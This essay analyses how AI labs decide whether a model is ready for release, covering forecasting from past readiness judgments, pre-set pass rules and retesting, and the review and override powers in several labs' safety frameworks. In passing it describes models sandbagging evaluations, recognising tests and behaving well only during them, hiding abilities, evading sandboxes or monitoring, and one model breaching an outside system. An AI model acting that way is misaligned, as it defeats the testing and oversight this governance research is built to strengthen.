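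Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also argue that projects overrun because they are complex and their scope changes after approval, and that researchers mistake this ordinary change for optimism. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that experienced planners know scope will change and still underestimate it every time. If the errors were innocent, they say, costs would fall below estimates about as often as they exceeded them.

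Overruns alone don't show that planners were biased. Suppose that planners' errors are perfectly balanced but funders approve the projects that look cheapest. They will mostly approve projects whose costs planners happened to underestimate, and most of those will overrun. Executives who release the models with the best-looking test results could be disappointed for the same reason. A lab can still correct its forecasts without knowing the cause. If judgments of a certain kind have failed 25% of the time, the next one deserves less trust whether the cause was optimism, selection or a changing world. The cause matters more when a lab wants to prevent the failures.

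The objection that teams can game the correction is harder to answer. A team that wants a budget of £100 million and expects a 57% uplift can submit an estimate of £64 million. An AI team that expects the executive to multiply its stated risk by ten can divide it by ten first. People with larger budgets are also tempted to spend the reserve because it is there. Flyvbjerg largely accepts this objection. He wrote in 2006 that the method has little potential where people deliberately misrepresent costs, unless independent bodies check the forecasts and inaccurate forecasters are penalized. Kahneman was more hopeful, telling Park that the outside view also reduces deliberate bias if an independent agency does the check. On either account, someone outside the team that wants the release should apply the correction.

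### Keeping a record of readiness judgments

A railway has a final cost, but a release has no single number that settles whether the model was ready. A lab would first need a question that somebody can answer later with a yes or a no. A reasonable one is "Did we materially revise this readiness judgment within 90 days?" The lab could count a revision as material if, because of a safety problem, it did any of the following:

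- withdrew the model or restricted access to it
- replaced or strengthened a safeguard that it had called sufficient
- moved the model to a higher risk category
- corrected a claim that had supported the decision to release

Someone outside the release team should apply these rules, because a team that judges its own record will be tempted to call a revision "routine maintenance". NASA did something similar when it didn't count cracked turbine blades as engine failures.

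Suppose a lab has made 12 such judgments and materially revised 3 of them, a simple rate of 25%. With so few cases, it is safer to start with a prior, an assumption about the rate made before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which has the effect of adding two imaginary judgments to the count, one that was revised and one that was not. The estimated chance of a material revision for the next release is then (3 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 4/14, or about 29%.

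The team responsible for that release puts the chance of a material revision at 2%. The record makes 2% look very doubtful as a general rate. If each of the 12 judgments had carried a 2% risk, a lab would see three or more revisions only about once in 650 such records. But the record is too short to establish that the true rate is 29%, since the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 54%.

The answer moves when the lab changes the class. Suppose that 4 of the 12 releases were major new models, of which the lab revised its judgment on 2, and the other 8 were smaller updates with 1 revision. Suppose also that several labs pool their records and find 5 revisions in 40 releases. The same calculation gives:

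| Reference class | Revised | Estimate for the next release | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the lab's releases | 3 of 12 | 29% | 9% to 54% |
| Major new models only | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% |
| Smaller updates only | 1 of 8 | 20% | 3% to 48% |
| Releases at several labs | 5 of 40 | 14% | 6% to 26% |

A team that wants to launch a major new model could defend using the pooled class and report 14%, while a sceptic could defend using the narrow one and report 50%. The lab can limit the argument by choosing the class before anyone knows what figure it gives, or by showing the executive all of the relevant rows, none of which is close to 2%.

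The team might still be right about this model, and the executive should let good evidence change the estimate. A 4/14 chance that the lab will revise its judgment means odds of 4 to 10, while a 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49. To justify lowering the estimate from 4/14 to 2%, the team needs evidence about 20 times as likely if the judgment is going to hold as if it is not. Passing the usual tests isn't enough, because the 12 earlier models passed them too. The team would need something new, such as a much longer period of monitored use or a test that would have caught the earlier problems.

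Some claims allow a correction more like the one for railways. Suppose a lab has measured failure rates for ten past safeguards, both in its own tests before release and in outside testers' attacks afterwards. The later rate was at most 3 times the earlier one for five of the safeguards, and at most 8 times for eight of them. If the team now reports a failure rate of 0.5%, the executive could plan for 1.5%, accepting an even chance that the later rate will be higher, or for 4%, accepting a 20% chance. These numbers are also invented, but a lab that keeps its test results could calculate real ones in an afternoon.

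A lab may already keep such a table privately. OpenAI's public log of changes to its system cards contains some of the information needed for one. A lab can't calculate a rate from public incidents, because they leave out the releases that went well. It would need to record every readiness judgment when it makes it, including the unremarkable ones.

### What a clean record can hide

Twelve cases is not many, since 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for useful results according to the Department for Transport's update. A lab's releases may also provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests. If three models in one family share a flaw, the record will show three revisions for what was a single mistake by the lab.

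Waiting for more releases only partly helps, because the models change while the record grows. A lab's record from chatbots may be a poor guide to an agent that works alone for days. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view is most valuable for projects unlike any the organisation has attempted, since optimism is greatest there, but he concedes that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology is new. Fusion power plants are an extreme case, because nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to estimate their cost by comparing them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. A lab could similarly group the first releases with each new kind of ability over several years, instead of grouping models by name or size.

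The record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If the invented lab detects 60% of its mistaken judgments within 90 days, its 3 known revisions suggest about 5 mistaken judgments in total, and the estimate rises from 29% to 43%. Better monitoring would uncover more failures and make the record look worse, so the record needs to show how closely the lab was watching each model. Otherwise, a lab could improve its record by monitoring less.

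If a team calls a model ready and an executive then cancels it on safety grounds, a list of releases will omit one of the most informative cases. Park's study also omits cancelled projects. Labs can avoid this gap by recording judgments instead of releases, starting when a team first says that a model is ready. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would belong in such a record if anyone had declared it ready before the safety results came in.

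With these precautions, a record could correct claims about events that happen fairly often and are discovered fairly soon. One example is a team's promise that a planned safeguard will be working by launch day, which is an ordinary schedule forecast and close to what the method was built for. A record could also correct claims that a model's risk category won't be revised, that ordinary users won't find a serious behaviour problem, or that a safeguard will withstand its first three months of attacks.

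The method is much less useful for checking a claim that a model isn't hiding abilities from its testers, because a lab might never find out that the claim was wrong. It is almost useless for checking a claim that a release has only a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and those outcomes matter most when assessing the risk of severe harm from a frontier model.

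If none of the 12 earlier releases led to a catastrophe, the formula gives (0 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 7%, for the next one. Executives shouldn't take that number seriously, because it comes almost entirely from the uniform prior. The clean record doesn't prove safety either. In the earlier example of a $200 billion harm and a $200 million delay, waiting was cheaper whenever the chance of catastrophe was above about 0.1%. The lab would need 998 releases in a row without a catastrophe for this formula to give an estimate that low.

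## Setting the pass rules before the results arrive

An executive can see from a lab's record how often "ready" has turned out to be wrong, but people who want a release can still argue about what the latest result means. Suppose a lab wants a safeguard that stops at least 99% of attacks. Its testers try 1,000 attacks and 14 succeed, so the safeguard misses its target. The release team then reviews the 14 and sincerely decides that 6 were unrealistic. That leaves 8 successes in 994 attacks, or 0.8%, and the safeguard passes.

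Like Anthropic with its staff survey, the team checked only the results it disliked. If the same share of the 986 blocked attacks were unrealistic, removing those too would leave 8 successful attacks out of about 571, and the failure rate would still be 1.4%.

A rule written before the tests could have prevented this. It might read:

> The safeguard passes if at most 5 of the 1,000 listed attacks succeed in each of two runs. Further runs count only after a change to the safeguard, and the report must include every run. An attack that testers could not score counts as successful. If the release team disputes a result, the lab holds the model back while the team makes its case.

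This rule sets a threshold, a safety margin, a limit on retests, a way to treat missing evidence and a burden of proof. Published safety frameworks cover some of these much better than others.

### What registration did to clinical trials

Medicine has tried this on a large scale. A drug trial measures many outcomes, and researchers who choose the main one after seeing the data can often find something that improved. In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers can name their main outcome in advance. Leading medical journals began requiring registration for publication in 2005, and a 2007 US law required it for many trials.

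Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart disease trials funded by one US government institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which were registered. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers in the earlier period could have presented as the main one.

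Registration may not explain the whole drop from 57% to 8%. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, so a new treatment had less room to help. But the size of the drop suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on choices researchers made late.

Registration also works poorly if nobody compares the results with the registered plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A lab could likewise write a good pass rule and then depart from it without saying so if nobody checks.

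### Thresholds in words and in numbers

OpenAI defines its capability thresholds in words. For example, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. People could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened", so OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

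OpenAI makes the final determination by holistic judgment rather than by the score alone. This is sensible when a test is faulty, but it also lets staff explain away a result they don't like. OpenAI also says in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that a high score does not establish that the model has it. A lab could keep most of the benefit of judgment by letting staff use it to turn a pass into a fail, while requiring a formal, recorded override to turn a fail into a pass.

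OpenAI also sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it gives no number for its overall standard of "sufficiently" minimizing the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

A measurement can also come too late to help. One definition calls AI self-improvement Critical when a model produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A lab could confirm this only after those months had passed. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists.

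Anthropic has largely given up on naming the deciding tests in advance. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), the company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that they may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

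Anthropic has kept some numbers, though. One of its tests for automated AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Until April 2026, the wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the pace of progress. Readers noticed the ambiguity, and Anthropic (2026) removed it. Such ambiguities are much easier to resolve before a model has passed the test under one reading but not the other.

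### How large the margin should be

The example rule allows only 5 successful attacks in 1,000, although the lab could tolerate 10, because a safeguard that is over the lab's limit can still pass a test by luck. A safeguard that really fails 1.2% of the time would let through 10 or fewer of 1,000 attacks about 35% of the time, but 5 or fewer only about 2% of the time. However, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well inside the lab's limit, would fail a single run under the stricter rule nearly 40% of the time.

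A dangerous-capability test also needs a margin because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model. For this reason, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. If OpenAI suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, it can work around the problem or use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would otherwise score.

Models can also cross a threshold between tests. In its February 2025 framework, since superseded, Google DeepMind set an "alert threshold" to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. It could move the alert threshold or test more often if models improved faster than expected. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and scores rise by up to 4 points a month. The alert threshold should be 48 if the lab tests every three months, and 36 if it tests every six.

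Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is still built around critical capability levels, though the company has added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and that its holistic assessment includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability." *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

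Anthropic's early experience shows how hard it is to measure a margin. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. In the same update, it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests, which is a fair reason, but a longer interval needs a larger margin, and Anthropic could not measure the margin it had.

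### Running the test again

Retesting can undermine a strict threshold without anyone changing it. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 20% of the time. If the team runs the test three times and reports the best result, the model is blocked only if it fails every run. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the model passes about 49% of the time.

The other rules depend on how often safe models pass. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a safe model passes each run 90% of the time, that 20% of the models a lab tests are unsafe, and that runs are independent.

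| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Passing models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Best of three | 49% | 99.9% | 11% |
| At least two of three must pass | 10% | 97% | 3% |
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 73% | 0.3% |

Requiring three passes nearly eliminates the unsafe models, but it also delays more than a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring two passes out of three lets through fewer unsafe models and delays fewer safe ones than a single run does, so a lab that can do three runs has little reason to do only one.

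Making the team report every run helps even if the lab keeps its lenient rule. If a model fails twice and then passes, an executive who hears only "it passed" and assumes there was one run would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 5%. Seeing all three results would raise that estimate to 78%, because a safe model would rarely fail two runs out of three.

Drug companies have exploited this gap. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to what medical journals published about them. The regulator considered 51% of the trials positive. Doctors reading the journals would have thought 94% were, mainly because companies had left many of the failures unpublished or presented them as successes.

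Repeating a test doesn't help if it is wrong in the same way each time. If one in five unsafe models can recognise the test and behave well throughout it, those models will pass three runs as easily as one, so the lab needs a different test.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score is bad news, so the cautious choice is instead to give the model several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used this technique, called best-of-N. A rule can cover both situations by requiring the team to report every run and base the decision on the most worrying one, unless the team chose another method beforehand.

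Retesting is legitimate when engineers have strengthened a safeguard and need to know whether it works. But if they fixed only the weaknesses behind the 14 successful attacks, passing the same 1,000 again would show little about new attacks. OpenAI dealt with this for Astra by checking that old attacks still failed and commissioning a new round. However, the main text of its Preparedness Framework doesn't limit reruns or require staff to list failed ones in the Capabilities Report.

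### When the evidence is missing

Evidence can be missing because nobody ran a test, testers ran out of time, or the model scored too high for the test to distinguish one level of danger from the next. A team under pressure can easily report any of these as "no evidence of a problem", so the pass rule has to specify what happens when evidence is missing.

Anthropic did this in 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A model could keep the lower ASL-2 protections only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But it could not clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for earlier models, so it applied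 the ASL-3 protections.

OpenAI had a similar doubt about Astra in August 2026, with greater consequences. It paused work on the model that did not meet its new security controls. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

Doubt did not always have this effect. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, although it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic therefore took on much of the extra burden but kept the more favourable label, which did not show its doubt.

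### Who has to prove what

Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers expected engineers to prove that the cold was dangerous. OpenAI's rules for Critical models instead put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

This clause is clearer than most in the framework, but OpenAI still had to interpret it. Fortune described the policy as a commitment to pause once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI paused some of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra had reached the threshold. By then, it also considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

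The clause leaves unclear whether "cannot rule out" triggers the halt or only a finding that the model is Critical does. It is also unclear whether "specified" means that the safeguards exist or that someone has written down what they should be. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could have satisfied this clause with a document, although another part of the framework requires the safeguards to be sufficient during development too. OpenAI's response seems to have been serious and costly, so these ambiguities may have done no harm this time, but a lab under more pressure could use them to avoid halting.

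Anthropic's "strong argument" standard also puts the burden on the developer. Anthropic recommends applying it with "very high evidentiary standards" once AI can automate most research, because AI systems might then produce much of the safety evidence and be able to manipulate it. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own.

The two approaches produced different results in the same month. While OpenAI was pausing work because of a threshold, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models and their risks were different, so this doesn't show that either company was wrong. An outsider can check whether a score is above a threshold much more easily than they can check a 186-page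 argument, though the threshold has to be set in the right place.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what that developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than that developer.

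Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, and contrasted this with an earlier promise to release nothing above "medium risk". This contrast is a little too sharp, because the earlier limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the newer clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards rather than abandon them.

One reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, strict limits on a similar model prevent fewer attacks and also inconvenience the people defending against them. But under the clause, the least careful company can determine how careful the others have to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could go down to 61% and still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk might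 prevent this, but OpenAI would be judging its own added risk against a world that the rival had already made more dangerous.

OpenAI did not rely on this clause to release Astra. It said that the safeguards were sufficient under the ordinary standard.

Anthropic has arranged its commitments the other way round, promising to follow its stricter recommendations in some situations where it is confident that relevant competitors are doing so too. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That could well be true, but the arrangement also means that Anthropic's strictest standards bind it least when its rivals are careless.

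### Rules rewritten as models approach them

A company can also change the rule. Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and a company may not be able to defend against every expert employee, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

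The largest change came in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out that its AI had reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, and on the 24th it replaced the whole policy. The current version sets a much higher threshold for automated research, which AI would meet only by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating progress. A separate threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, so the company did not simply drop the concern behind the old threshold.

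Anthropic also withdrew its promise to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Instead, it now publishes risk reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It has revised the policy four more times since, most recently in July. One revision clarified that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

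OpenAI announced its own rewrite in August 2026, saying that recent progress called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, and Axios reported that most of it dates from 2023. The case for a rewrite has some merit, because the framework concentrates on models that OpenAI is about to release, while the model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing.

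So far there is a set of separate measures rather than a new framework. Monitoring is now compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This rule is fairly easy to apply because it sets the threshold by comparison with a known model. In September, OpenAI proposed documentation that would ideally amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. It calls these "an aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

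These measures are mostly stricter than what came before, so rewriting a framework near a threshold doesn't have to mean weakening it. But a company is most likely to notice that a rule is badly designed when the rule is about to restrict it, and outsiders then can't easily tell whether the flaw is real or an excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop these policies with METR in 2023, says one of their original goals was to create "forcing functions", so that a company would have to work urgently on safeguards before it could train a more capable model. A rule creates much less urgency if the company expects to rewrite it when the safeguards are late.

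*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, is more forgiving. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, and it says the new reports are valuable, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Openly weakening a promise informs the public better than breaking it, but it still leaves fewer barriers to releasing a model after a worrying result.

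### The cost of a rigid rule

A precise rule can still test the wrong thing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers that the company has named and can measure. Firmer pass marks would not have stopped the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because none of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy.

Tests also become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. A rule that allowed only the original test would have prevented this improvement. Rigid deadlines can also prevent better testing. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 gave its staff time to test the model better.

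Clinical researchers face this too, and are allowed to amend their plans. The registry keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so readers can see whether a change came before or after the results. A lab could do the same, and if it changes a test or threshold while a model is under review, it could also report the verdict under both the old rule and the new one. OpenAI came close to this when it published Astra's perfect score alongside the results of the replacement test.

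Anthropic already publishes dated versions of its policy and marks the changes in most of them. For each release, it could add one line stating whether the model would also have passed under the previous version. If the model would have failed, the revision changed the result, and the executive needs to know that before approving the release.

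## Who reviews, who decides and who can overrule

A pass rule restrains a release only if the people who want the release can't set it aside. At every large lab, the company's own staff write the safety report, and somebody more senior decides what to do about it. Reviewers in between could stop a judgment from being stated more confidently as it moves up the company, but only if they can disagree with the person they advise without risk to themselves.

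The table below compares five labs. The rows for Meta and xAI describe the frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed in December 2025. "Undisclosed" means the document does not assign the power to anyone in particular, though the company may have a private procedure.

| Lab and document | Reviews the evidence | Decides on release | Can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
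| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Board |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 (July 2026), with the release procedure from v2.2 (May 2025) | Internal and sometimes external experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions |
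| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework v3.1 (April 2026) | An "appropriate governance function" | Launch Review forum | Unclear |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | A multidisciplinary team, as needed | A leadership team | Undisclosed |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### OpenAI's advisers and the executive who appoints them

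Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership (the chief executive or a designate) appoints the members of the SAG for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair. Leadership can also make the final decision without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

A SAG member who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has to tell the person who will decide, within a year, whether they keep their seat. Project managers in a similar position were more likely to slant their reports. SAG members are senior people with other jobs at OpenAI, so losing the seat wouldn't leave them without a living, but the same executive has influence over those jobs too. OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, but they also let leadership replace an awkward member the next year without having to dismiss them.

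Under OpenAI's framework, the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The framework doesn't state how many members the group has or whether they vote first, and both details matter. Suppose a group has seven members who judge independently. Each member objects to 70% of the releases that are not ready and mistakenly objects to 20% of those that are.

| Who settles the question | Unready releases stopped | Ready releases held back |
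|---|---|---|
| The chair alone | 70% | 20% |
| A majority of the seven | 87% | 3% |
| Any single member | Over 99.9% | 79% |

The majority does better than the chair on both counts because the members' mistakes partly cancel out. A veto for every member would stop nearly all the bad releases and four-fifths of the good ones. A sensible chair listens to the others, so OpenAI's real results probably fall between the first two rows. All the members also read the same two reports, and if a caveat has already been dropped from those reports, seven people can miss it as easily as one.

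A chair's ruling can also hide disagreement. The chief executive could receive the same recommendation to release whether all seven members agreed or the chair overrode four of them. OpenAI requires the SAG to give its reasons, so a conscientious chair would mention the split, but the appendix doesn't require the chair to do so.

### What OpenAI's board can see

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports and information. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. None of the other four labs has described a power to reverse decisions as clearly.

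However, the committee gets its information mostly from leadership, and the appendix does not require leadership to brief it before each release. If a board reads only the chief executive's account, a warning can weaken again before it reaches the board. The board can demand any document, but it won't know to ask for one unless it suspects that the document exists.

A lab's board may know little about a release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness. ChatGPT also came out before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework. Altman's dismissal in November 2023 showed how hard it can be for a board to use its formal powers. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute wasn't over a particular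 release, but any director thinking of reversing a release decision would remember it.

The committee has become more independent since then. When OpenAI (2024) formed it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four leaders, and so would have been overseeing his own decisions. He left in September 2024. OpenAI said at the time that the committee would receive regular reports on its models and hear regularly from the safety and security teams. If those teams speak candidly, a warning can reach the board even if the reports leave it out. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, chairs the committee. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, will join. Directors with this kind of technical expertise are much more likely to ask what "tested" means in a safety report.

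The committee's powers have grown too. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general announced the terms on which OpenAI could restructure. Under those terms, the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer version of Appendix B. Its August post promising to revise the Preparedness Framework covers monitoring, alignment and security but not who decides, though the revision could still change the arrangements in Appendix B.

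### Whether OpenAI broke up its preparedness team

There has also been a dispute about the people who supply the SAG's evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article on 18 August. Constantin also acknowledged that OpenAI should have been asked to comment for the original version.

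The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff inside existing teams, and OpenAI doesn't dispute that. The two accounts differ mainly on whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

Constantin was concerned that no single team now has the whole picture, which is reasonable because the risks interact. OpenAI's framework notes that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. If the cyber specialists discovered such an ability, the biology specialists, who rely on the same monitoring, could meanwhile write a reassuring report in good faith. Jain or the SAG would have to put the two findings together, and neither report alone would look alarming enough to prompt them to do so.

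On the other hand, specialists who work beside the people building a safeguard may hear sooner that it doesn't work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported change, and Jain explained why. So OpenAI can still decide against a release under the new arrangement, at least when a model clearly fails a test.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic gives the release decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff sent them a report on the model's capabilities. When the stakes were high, they usually asked for internal and external comments before making the final decision. If they chose to release the model, they had to share their decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before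 going ahead. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in version 3.4 as similar in purpose to the earlier ones.

The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. In 2023, the company said it expected the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years.

Sending the underlying report along with the decision is a good defence against drift toward optimism, because a director can compare what the evaluators wrote with what the executives concluded. But the directors and trustees received the report only after the executives had decided, and the procedure required that they be informed but did not require their approval.

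The second decision-maker helps only if that person would sometimes refuse a release that the chief executive would approve. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can contradict a chief executive much more easily than someone on a one-year appointment can. But a co-founder also owns part of the company, and a chief science officer has helped build the model under review.

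According to GovAI, the newer policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a decision to go ahead when Anthropic's case rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This stronger check is sensible because nearly any company can tell itself that its rivals are doing the same thing anyway. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent requirement for its own clause about rivals.

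Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to eventually determine whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members complements the forum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The council might let a warning bypass managers who want a launch, or it might discuss only long-term strategy. Outsiders have little evidence about which it does.

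Google DeepMind's framework also lets an "appropriate governance function" skip a full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if that body considers the remaining risk acceptable. The rule doesn't name the body, so outsiders can't judge whether its members depend on the executives who want the trial, though the waiver itself may be reasonable for a small trial. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the document's governance section "thin".

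The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI. It gathered evidence up to 3 June and asked seven experts to grade nine companies. According to the index, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. The index urges the company to appoint an executive risk officer.

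The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta had improved its framework since the previous edition, but the institute still wanted the company to set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework. Both companies have since published fuller frameworks, so the gaps in the table may have narrowed.

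For governance and accountability, the experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index's specific recommendations are more useful than its grades. Three of the four indicators in this category concern whistleblowing, so the grades are limited evidence about release decisions. Companies also earn credit in another category for answering the institute's own survey.

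The first recommendation for OpenAI is to remove leadership's power to override the SAG, which is the most obvious gap in Appendix B. This wouldn't achieve much alone, because leadership would still appoint the members and the chair every year, and executives who couldn't overrule a cautious group would have more reason to appoint an agreeable one. An override at least leaves a rejected recommendation for the board to find, whereas a group chosen for its optimism wouldn't make one. Letting the board appoint the chair, for a longer term, would probably do more than removing the override.

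### The case for letting an executive decide

There are two good reasons to leave the final decision with an executive. The SAG assesses a short list of severe harms, and somebody has to weigh those against the model's benefits to its users, including any who would use it to prevent harm. It is also easier to hold one person responsible than a committee whose members can each say they went along with the others. The second reason is slightly weaker at OpenAI because the chief executive can delegate the decision.

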